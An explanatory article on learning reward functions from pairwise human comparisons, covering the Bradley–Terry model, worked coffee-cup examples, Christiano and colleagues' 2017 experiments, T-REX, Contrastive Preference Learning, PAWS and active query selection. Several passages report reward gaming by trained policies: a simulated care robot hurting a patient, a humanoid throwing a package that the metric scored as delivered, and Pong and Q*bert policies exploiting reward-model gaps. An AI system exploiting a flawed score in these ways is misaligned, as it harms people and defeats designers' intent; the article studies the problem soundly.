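# Learning Rewards from Pairwise Human Preferences Without Written Explanations

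## How a choice between two behaviours becomes a reward

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what counts as doing a task well. A person watches two short recordings of the robot and picks the better one, without giving a reason. A program turns many such choices into a numerical score for behaviour, and the robot then practises until its behaviour earns a high score. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Its best-known use is in helping to train the large language models behind today's chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

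### Why robots need a score, and why people write bad ones

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a way to tell good trials from bad ones. It uses a *reward function*, a rule that gives a numerical score to each combination of state and action. For a robot arm, a state might consist of the joint angles and the position of whatever the gripper holds. The full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of it is a *segment*. The sum of the scores along a trajectory is its *return*. The robot chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is no better than the measure it optimises, which here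 is the reward function.

Engineers have usually written reward functions by hand, as weighted sums of features. A *feature* is a measurable property of behaviour, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and its weight sets how much a unit of it is worth. These sums can leave out things that matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for programs in which a language model writes and revises reward code, includes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot earned at least 75 per cent of the reward that ships with the simulator, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram load and enough to cause severe pain. The behaviour did badly on the simulator's separate score for what people prefer, but hurting the patient lowered the task score little or not at all.

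Adding a missing term to a reward function means choosing a weight for it, and people are poor at choosing weights. Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare the return from staying parked with the return from driving half the route and then crashing. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving would have a higher return than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their numbers, and all eight had used some form of trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably.

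Some weights have no defensible value. For example, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of medical treatment that set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Other things that people care about cannot be measured. A program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but cleanliness requires other evidence, according to the robot learning survey *Physical AI* (2026).

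### Four sources of reward

Designing rewards by hand is the oldest approach, and it now includes code written by language models, which can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid that would walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. A humanoid trained with reward code from Eureka, an earlier program that revises its code using only numerical results, threw the package instead, and the benchmark's measure of success counted the throw as a delivery.

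A second source is the *demonstration*, a trajectory that a person, or a policy standing in for one, produces to show the task, whether well or badly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, usually by assuming that they are close to optimal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several difficulties. Many reward functions explain the same demonstration, good demonstrations are not always available, and a robot that learns from them struggles to do better than its teacher. People also often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone who drives aggressively may well want a self-driving car to drive more timidly.

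In a *comparison*, a person sees two trajectories or segments and picks the better one without giving a reason. Each such question is a *query*. Knox and colleagues note that people find it hard to score trajectories consistently, while saying which of two is better is sometimes easy. To judge between two single actions, a person has to foresee where each will lead. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, therefore consider whole trajectories the least demanding to compare, because the person can already see the outcome. This makes the algorithm's task harder, because it has to work out which moments in the trajectory led to the preference. Wirth and colleagues also warn that if the two trajectories start from different situations, the person may be choosing between the situations rather than between the robot's ways of handling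 them.

In *annotated feedback*, the person also says what was better or why, either by naming a feature or in free language. For example, "The second one, because it kept away from the laptop" is a comparison with a *rationale*, a short written reason. The choice alone carries at most one bit of information, as much as a single yes-or-no answer. The reason can carry much more, but it takes the person time to write and requires a program that can interpret the words.

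A reward can draw on both a designer's choices and comparisons. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), a designer first chooses the features, and comparisons then narrow down the weights. An AI model can also make the comparisons, so *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) separates the rewards that people supply from those that AI models supply.

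### From a choice to a probability

Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. Two features describe each trajectory, both on a scale from 0 to 1: the arm's average speed and its average distance from the laptop, called clearance. The person's true weights are 1 for speed and 2 for clearance. Each step contributes its share of the averages, so the step rewards add up to the return.

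| Trajectory | Speed | Clearance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.8 |

B has the higher return, but people sometimes choose the other option by mistake, especially when the two returns are close. A useful model therefore gives a probability for each answer, and the standard model follows from a single assumption about odds.

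Suppose that the odds are 2 to 1 that a person prefers B to A, and 3 to 1 that the same person prefers some third trajectory C to B. The assumption is that odds multiply along the chain, which makes them 6 to 1 for C over A. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1955. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Now fix any one trajectory as a reference, and let the strength λ of every other trajectory be the logarithm of its odds against that reference. The log-odds between any two trajectories must then equal the difference of their strengths:

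$$\log\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)} = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$$

Here $B \succ A$ means that the person prefers B to A. Reward learning adds one more assumption, that strength is proportional to return: $\lambda = \beta R$, where $R$ is the return. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, solving for the first gives the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(B) - R(A))}}$$

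The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the returns are equal.

The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher return. At β = 0 the person picks either option with probability 0.5. In the cup example the returns differ by 0.6, so the person picks B with probability 0.65 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 5. If the returns differed by only 0.1, the person would pick the better trajectory with probability 0.62 even at β = 5. Wirth and colleagues write β as the slope of the logistic curve. Because β multiplies the return, doubling β has the same effect as doubling both weights, so choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the weights.

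The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that any two trajectories can be compared on a single scale. When a robot pursues several goals, however, one trajectory can be better on one goal and worse on another, and the framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues lets a person judge the two incomparable. The Bradley–Terry model can represent that judgement only as a tie or as noise.

### From many choices to a reward model

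So far the weights were known and the choice was uncertain. Learning reverses this: the program has a record of choices and looks for the weights that make the record most probable. Assuming that the choices are independent, it multiplies the probabilities of all the answers that the person actually gave. In practice it takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign so that lower is better. The result is the *negative log-likelihood*, the loss that training minimises:

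$$L(w) = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_w(\text{chosen}_i) - R_w(\text{rejected}_i))}}$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $i$ indexes the queries. With weights of 1 and 2 and β = 1, a choice of B adds 0.44 to the loss and a choice of A adds 1.04. At β = 5, they add 0.05 and 3.05. A program that assumes a very reliable judge will therefore change its weights a lot to fit one mistaken choice.

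Suppose the program starts with both weights and β set to 1. The returns are then 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.52. The person chooses B. B has 0.4 less speed and 0.5 more clearance than A, and the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it changes fastest, depends on this difference. The program moves the weights along the difference, by a larger amount when the answer was less probable. With a step size of 1, the weight on speed falls to 0.81, the weight on clearance rises to 1.24, and the probability of B rises to 0.57. Answers to further queries move the weights in other directions, until no change to the weights would make the full record of answers more probable.

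If the program assumed that every answer was correct, it would not need probabilities. The choice of B would rule out every pair of weights in which the weight on clearance is less than 0.8 times the weight on speed, and later answers would rule out more. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* takes this geometric approach. It is simpler, but a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights, which the logistic model avoids.

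A *reward model* is a reward function that a program has learned from data. It can be a weighted sum, as here, or a neural network that takes in states and actions directly, as in most work since 2017; the loss stays the same. According to Wirth and colleagues, the main advantage of learning a score, rather than learning a policy directly from the choices, is that the score applies to new trajectories without another question to the person, so the robot can practise at length between queries. The process typically runs in a loop. The robot produces trajectories, the person compares some of them, the program refits the reward model, and the robot trains against the new version and produces better trajectories to compare. However, the policy can exploit any error in the reward model, just as it can with a reward written by hand.

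### Origins

The statistics used here date back to 1927, when the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed measuring sensations and attitudes by asking people to compare things in pairs. In his model, each item produces an impression that varies at random from one occasion to the next, and the person reports whichever impression is stronger. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of a choice follows the cumulative normal curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at a version with a logistic curve at about the same time, while working out how to rank chess players who had not all met. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is now named, rediscovered it independently in 1952. The choice between the two curves rarely matters because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the fitted models are usually very similar.

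Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea in 2011 and 2012. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind, because an expert can say what a swarm should achieve but can hardly write a reward for one member or act out its part. Their robot performed a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the program estimated a score from the rankings and used it to find the next policy to perform. They aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. In *APRIL* (2012), the same three researchers had the program select which behaviour to show next, and a couple of dozen rankings were then enough on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling cancer treatment. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues independently introduced preferences in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*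 (2011), which ranked the actions available in each state, and their 2012 paper added the formal framework. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short snippets of trajectories from a common starting state, arguing that people can judge these more easily. They also stressed that the expert need not share a language with the machine. Their experiments showed that the mathematics worked, but didn't test how well people would do, because the "expert" was a program that already knew the target policy and answered with some random error.

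In the cup example, B was both slower than A and farther from the laptop. A person worried about the laptop would choose B, and so would a person who only wanted to keep the coffee in the cup, so the recorded choice doesn't show which reason they had. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think comparisons alone are enough, because a large and varied set of choices will reveal what people care about without explanations. Others think comparisons are enough if the program chooses its questions well, by asking about pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. A third group thinks people should also give their reasons, because a short explanation can immediately resolve an ambiguity that might remain after many choices.

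## The case for comparisons alone

The case for comparisons alone starts from the fact that people can often judge behaviour they can neither perform nor describe. Anyone who watches a few backflips can say which was the cleanest, but few could do one, and fewer still could write one down as a formula over joint angles and speeds. Asking for reasons would limit the feedback to what people can put into words, whereas a choice can also reflect things they notice but cannot name.

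Comparisons also need little preparation. The person does not have to learn which features the program measures, agree with anyone on what "careful" means, or apply a numerical scale consistently over hundreds of ratings. The program does not have to interpret language. Each answer enters the negative log-likelihood directly, and a neural network that minimises this loss can learn patterns that no engineer listed as a feature. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons in this way to train a general-purpose reward model for robots.

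One more choice could settle the ambiguity in the cup example, where choosing the slow, distant trajectory fits both a worry about the laptop and a worry about spilling the coffee. Suppose the next pair shows a slow arm close to the laptop and a fast arm far from it. Someone worried about the laptop would pick the fast arm, and someone worried about spilling would pick the slow one. If the robot's behaviour varies enough, pairs like this will come up without anyone planning them.

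Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculated how fast the ambiguity could shrink. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, so each correct comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. If the planes fall at random, each comparison halves the volume of weights that remain, and seven comparisons remove 99 per cent of it. They acknowledge that the planes from real comparisons do not fall at random. When there are many features, a large cut in volume can also leave a wide range of weights. In a space of 100 weights, a ball with 1 per cent of the original volume still has more than 95 per cent of the original radius. The calculation shows that comparisons can narrow the possibilities quickly, but only experiments can show whether they narrow them enough to train a robot.

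### Training from one-second clips

The best-known experiment comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier systems had learned weights for hand-made features, mostly on small problems. This one used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and the people who made the comparisons knew nothing about the algorithm.

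Their system runs all three parts of the usual loop, acting, comparing and refitting, at the same time. While a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy in a simulator, the system takes pairs of segments from the policy's trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks the left or right clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs the person could not judge.

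The clips last one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer the average query. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clip length for which rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. Shortening clips further saved almost no time, because raters still needed a while to understand the situation. Single frames worked much worse and would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Whole trajectories, which Akrour and colleagues had used, take longer to watch. The 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work in less than ten times the human time.

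The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with one change. The program assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, so it never gives any answer a probability below 5 per cent. This limits the loss from a single answer to about 3, however badly the answer fits, and so prevents one mistaken answer from greatly distorting the reward model. The reward model is an *ensemble*, usually of three networks, whose outputs the program averages. Each network trains on its own random resample of the answers. The program first shows the person the pairs on which the networks disagree most. This was an early form of active query selection, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

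Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and on seven Atari video games. These benchmarks come with hand-written rewards, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure its progress. To remove other hints about the reward, they blanked out the scores on the game screens and stopped the simulator from ending an attempt when a robot fell over, since the learner could have inferred from the ending alone that falling was bad.

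On the robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match a policy trained on the hand-written reward. Some answers came from people, and others were simulated by a program using the hidden hand-written reward. The human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated ones to equally useful. With 1,400 simulated answers, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better on average than those trained on the hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave credit to any behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the policy was rewarded earlier.

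The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human answers, the system learned a good deal on most games, and on the driving game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score. Reaching another car by random exploration is hard in Enduro, and people rewarded any progress towards passing one. But on Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even policies trained on simulated answers never matched those trained on the score.

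The researchers then turned to behaviour for which no reward existed. They answered 900 queries in less than an hour, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from another 800 answers. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes the backflip training as 900 bits of feedback, which is about as much information as 113 characters of plain text.

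The claim that comparisons did this alone needs qualifying, because the contractors who answered most of the queries on the benchmark tasks had written instructions. For the hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break near-ties. Someone had therefore already put the goal into words, although only the raters received them, not the program. The instructions even improved on the benchmark in one task, where raters of a four-legged robot were told to put standing upright first and their answers worked better than simulated ones. The backflip is a purer case, because its judges used their own idea of a good flip, but the evidence for its success is a video rather than a score.

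The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the answers at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what the model missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever. The researchers concluded that people need to keep answering questions as the policy changes. They could afford this in 2017 because about 5,000 answers took five hours of work and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one game cost about $25.

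### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Collecting answers throughout training still requires a person to be available the whole time. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used a ranking made once, before training begins. Their method, T-REX, takes a handful of demonstrations, which can all be bad, ranked from worst to best, and learns a reward function that gives the better ones higher returns.

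A robot that imitates a poor demonstration will also perform poorly. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it usually assumes the demonstrations are close to optimal. It can also produce a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. A single ranked pair excludes that solution, because the preferred trajectory must have the higher return.

Suppose three people steer the arm with the coffee cup at the same speed, with clearances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the laptop, and someone ranks the larger clearances higher. A policy that imitates the best demonstration keeps a clearance of 0.6. A reward function that fits the ranking gives clearance a positive weight, so a policy that maximises that reward will try 0.8 or 0.9, which nobody demonstrated. But the ranking contains no information about clearances above 0.6, so the learned reward will favour a larger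 clearance even if the arm has to lean off the desk to reach it.

T-REX trains its reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, using only what a camera or simulator would record and not the demonstrator's actions. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs, which is too little data to train a neural network well. For most tasks, T-REX therefore draws 5,000 or 6,000 pairs of short segments from the demonstrations and assumes that any segment of a better demonstration beats any segment of a worse one. Many of these labels are wrong, but they are right more often than not. For most of the games, T-REX also starts the better demonstration's segment no earlier than the worse one's, which encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

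Most of the demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents that had stopped training early, and the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. The table gives some of the results, as game scores for Atari games and distance travelled for the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
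| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 demonstrations | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Ant, worst 40 demonstrations | 54.6 | 7.3 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. An earlier method that combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons gathered during training beat its best demonstration in three of nine games, although its demonstrations were much better and so harder to beat. On the robot tasks, T-REX kept a hand-written penalty for large joint forces, so part of the reward did not come from the ranking.

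T-REX scored nothing on Hero, a maze game in which the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. With demonstrations from human novices, it beat the best of them in three of five games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman, which also involve mazes and competing goals. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected answers only at the start. In both cases the reward model had learned to reward something that merely accompanied better play, a problem known as causal confusion. Even the enormous Q*bert score came from a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appeared in no demonstration and that the reward model had not predicted well.

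T-REX often worked despite errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated about 15 per cent of pairs being in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations and took the majority answer for each pair. These answers agreed with the true scores on 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the answers were least accurate, the policy scored almost nothing.

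The later 2019 paper by Brown, Goo and Niekum gives a condition under which the learned policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator's average:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is the room for improvement, which is the true expected return of the best possible policy, $J(\pi^*)$, minus the average return of the demonstrations, $J(D)$. Poor demonstrations leave more room, which makes the guarantee easier to meet. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's accumulated features are from those of the best policy, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error the learned reward makes in any state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a largest error of 0.01 contributes 2 to the right-hand side and an error of 0.1 contributes 20, while the highest possible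 return is 100 if step rewards lie between 0 and 1. The error term is the hard part because it covers every state, including those no demonstration visited.

The same paper introduced D-REX, which needs no human rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of randomness to the policy's actions, and ranks the less random behaviour above the more random. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes an alternative to both methods, objects that more randomness may not always mean worse behaviour in complicated tasks. It adds that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward function before training a policy on it, so the policy can reach states for which the reward model has no data.

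### From comparisons to a policy

A reward model is useful only if a robot can learn from it, and researchers have developed several ways to get from comparisons to a policy. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps acting and collecting new experience while the person keeps making comparisons. Errors in the reward model then tend to show up in the robot's behaviour, where the person can correct them. The drawback is that the robot needs a lot of practice, partly because the system discards experience after using it. This matters little in a simulator but a great deal on a physical robot, which moves in real time and wears out. Its successor, PEBBLE (2021), needs less practice because it stores old experience and scores it again whenever the reward model changes.

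In offline learning, the program does no new practice. It starts from a fixed collection of trajectories, asks people to compare some of them, and fits a reward model. It then scores every step in the collection and computes a policy from the scored data. Nobody corrects the reward model later, which is the problem that produced the Pong rallies. Offline algorithms therefore tend to be pessimistic, meaning they mark down actions that the data does not cover. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that such an algorithm needs only one change to learn from comparisons. It fits the reward by logistic regression, where numerical scores for each trajectory would call for ordinary regression. The paper also proves a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short, assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

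A third route skips the reward model. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume that people judge each action by its *advantage*, which is the difference between the expected outcome after that action and the expected outcome under the best policy. A segment's strength in the Bradley–Terry model is then the sum of its advantages rather than its return. This can explain preferences between segments with equal returns. If a robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal, a segment in which it moves towards the goal without arriving has a return of zero, and so does one in which it moves away, yet most people would prefer the first.

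The next step uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a version in which a policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Under the best policy $\pi^*$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is tied to its advantage $A^*$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \quad \text{so} \quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here α sets the size of the bonus. Because the advantage is just the logarithm of the policy's own probability, multiplied by a constant, the program can put the policy directly into the preference model. Leaving out the discount factor, the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to segment $\sigma^-$ becomes

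$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_{\sigma^+} \log \pi(a \mid s) \,-\, \sum_{\sigma^-} \log \pi(a \mid s)\right)}}$$

In an example with α = 1 and two actions per segment, the current policy might give the preferred actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the rejected actions 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.25 and 0.10, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.25 / 0.35, or 0.71. Training raises this probability by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. The method needs no reinforcement learning and has no reward model for the policy to exploit. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way of training language models on comparisons, is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both start from the same state.

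Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons from a person who fits their assumption, the method finds the best policy. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that are not in the data. The practical version therefore gives less weight to the rejected segments, which keeps the policy closer to recorded behaviour.

Contrastive Preference Learning beat the earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when it had one comparison for every two segments. Learning from camera images, it took 10.2 hours, against 16.5 for a standard offline method that first fits a reward model, and it used less than a quarter as many parameters. However, these experiments used simulated answers, and in some of them the program compared every pair among 2,500 segments, making about 3.1 million comparisons, far more than any person could make.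 Results with 100 to 500 human answers varied: Contrastive Preference Learning scored 109 against the standard method's 89 on one set of data from a hopping robot, but 48 against 72 on one from a walking robot. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) has since used the method with an AI model's answers instead of a person's.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested the routes on equal terms, running several methods on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with either 50 or 500 comparisons. The collections mixed recordings from four policies that ranged from poor to good, and the best of the four supplied the simulated answers. The table shows the average success rate.

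| Method | How it uses the comparisons | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Ignores them | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | Trains the policy directly | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | Fits a score for each step, then learns offline | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | Fits a score with a larger network, then learns offline | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | Fits a score and applies it to whole segments | 51.6% | 78.2% |

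With 500 comparisons, every method in the table that used them did clearly better than imitation. With 50, the gains were small, and Contrastive Preference Learning did worse than training that ignored the answers. Skipping the reward model makes training simpler, but on these tasks it did not make better use of scarce feedback.

PAWS does better than other methods because of how it handles a long-standing problem, working out which moments led to a preference. A comparison constrains only the total score of a segment. If a five-step segment deserves a total of 10, the network can give 2 to each step or all 10 to one of them, and both fit the answer equally well. Most methods still train the policy on the individual step scores. PAWS instead imitates every action in a segment, with a weight that grows exponentially with the segment's total, so it doesn't depend on how that total is split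 among the steps. When Taranovic and colleagues switched the same system to single-step scores, success with 500 comparisons fell from 78 per cent to between 63 and 67 per cent. The drawback is that when a segment mixes good and bad actions, PAWS gives all of them the same weight.

Learning about movement before asking for any comparisons can also reduce the number needed. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a network on recordings without any reward, so that it learns which situations tend to follow from which actions. The network can represent each of many tasks as a list of a few hundred numbers, and the comparisons are used mainly to find the right list. With 2,000 simulated comparisons, the method scored an average of 826 on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The best of five other methods, which had the true reward for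 10,000 steps, scored 619. In two of the four groups of tasks, though, at least one of those five did better. Cutting the comparisons on the four-legged tasks from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 per cent.

Mistaken answers have also become less of a problem. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark on which both the 2017 method and PEBBLE deteriorated significantly once the simulated judge began to make errors. When Yang and colleagues reversed 20 per cent of the answers at random, their method declined gradually and stayed ahead of its rivals. Random reversals are a mild test, however, because they cancel out over many answers, unlike the errors of a person who consistently misjudges one kind of behaviour.

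Much of the evidence for comparisons alone has this weakness. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences takes its answers from a known reward function, because people are too expensive. A simulated judge applies a single, fixed standard, computed from the same states and actions that the reward model receives. Taranovic and colleagues, however, recruited ten people, each of whom made 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. PAWS succeeded 86 per cent of the time at opening a door, compared with 74 per cent for imitation, and 56 per cent of the time at pressing a button, compared with 45 per cent. On the door task, two of the methods that train the policy directly from the answers did worse than imitation, at about 55 per cent.

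## The case for choosing the questions well

Supporters of the second view also ask only which of two behaviours is better, but they choose the pairs deliberately. A program learns almost nothing from many comparisons because it can already predict the answer from earlier ones. If it first works out which pair it would learn most from, the person has fewer questions to answer. Prior knowledge also reduces the number of questions, because it makes many reward functions unlikely before the person has answered anything.

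*Active query selection* means choosing each query for the information its answer is expected to provide. This requires a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, because a single best-fitting function is not enough to find pairs that the likely candidates rank differently.

### Halving what remains

In the cup example, trajectory A has speed 0.8 and clearance 0.2, and trajectory B has speed 0.4 and clearance 0.7. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which trajectory is better, so we can scale them to sum to 1 and call the weight on clearance $w$ and the weight on speed $1 - w$. The person's true weights of 1 for speed and 2 for clearance then give $w \approx 0.67$. The program is not given this value and starts with a uniform belief over $w$ between 0 and 1. Suppose for now that the person never makes a mistake.

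The return of A is $0.8(1-w) + 0.2w = 0.8 - 0.6w$, and the return of B is $0.4(1-w) + 0.7w = 0.4 + 0.3w$. The two are equal at $w = 0.44$, so choosing B shows that $w$ is above 0.44. Before asking, the program gave B a probability of 0.56 and A a probability of 0.44. When answers are free of error, the expected information in an answer is its *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable it is:

$$-0.56 \log_2 0.56 - 0.44 \log_2 0.44 = 0.99 \text{ bits}$$

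This was nearly a perfect question, since the maximum is 1 bit. The next one should split the remaining range, from 0.44 to 1, at its midpoint of 0.72. When one trajectory is faster and the other keeps farther away, the returns are equal at

$$w = \frac{\text{difference in speed}}{\text{difference in speed} + \text{difference in clearance}}$$

The program therefore needs a pair in which the cautious option gives up a lot of speed for a little clearance. Suppose C has a speed of 0.9 and a clearance of 0.3, and D has a speed of 0.25 and a clearance of 0.55. The differences are 0.65 and 0.25, so the break-even weight is 0.65 / 0.90, or 0.72. Our person chooses C, which narrows the range to 0.44 to 0.72 and provides one full bit of information. A pair with a break-even weight of 0.3 would have provided no information, because everyone whose $w$ is above 0.44 would answer it the same way.

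After the first question, six more that each halve the remaining range narrow $w$ to a range less than 0.01 wide. This is binary search, and the Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the general rule that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If the break-even weights fell at random between 0 and 1, it would take around 200 questions to reach an average width of 0.01, since most of them would miss the shrinking range. The steady halving that Brown, Goo and Niekum assumed in their estimate is possible with well-chosen questions but not with random ones.

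### Volume removal and the driving experiment

With more than two features, the candidate weights fill a region with several dimensions, and each comparison cuts it with a plane. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that chooses the question expected to remove the most volume from the region. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail.

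The program starts with a uniform probability distribution over a ball of weights and draws a random sample from it. It then searches for the pair of trajectories that would remove the most volume, shows them to the person and uses the answer to update the distribution. Because people make mistakes, the program keeps the weights on the losing side of the plane but multiplies their probability by a factor that gets smaller the more strongly those weights favor the rejected trajectory. Then it draws a new sample and repeats.

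For two trajectories, the search comes down to a simple rule. Let $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ be the program's probabilities for the two answers, averaged over its belief. The volume it can count on removing, whichever way the person answers, is

$$\min\{P(A),\, P(B)\}$$

The score is highest when both probabilities are one half. In the cup example, A against B scores 0.44, and C against D scores the maximum of 0.5.

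The program searches over the controls of the simulated car, so it generates new trajectories instead of picking them from a list. Its questions can therefore include situations that rarely occur in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated road with two cars. Each query fixed the starting positions and the other car's movements, and showed two ways the person's car could drive over the next five time steps. The return was a weighted sum of five features covering the edges of the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A simulated judge with the true weights answered the queries. Sadigh measured progress by the average cosine of the angle between the program's sampled weights and the true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.

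After 200 queries, the belief had settled close to the true weights. Sadigh compared the method with two simpler ones. One drew two sets of weights at random from the current belief and showed the best drive under each, and the other chose its queries from a fixed collection of pairs. The full method got significantly closer to the true weights than either. In a further test, the programs could query any combination of feature differences without finding drives that produced it. Active selection still helped, but building queries from scratch was no better than choosing from a fixed set. Building queries therefore helped in the first test because good pairs of drives are hard to find.

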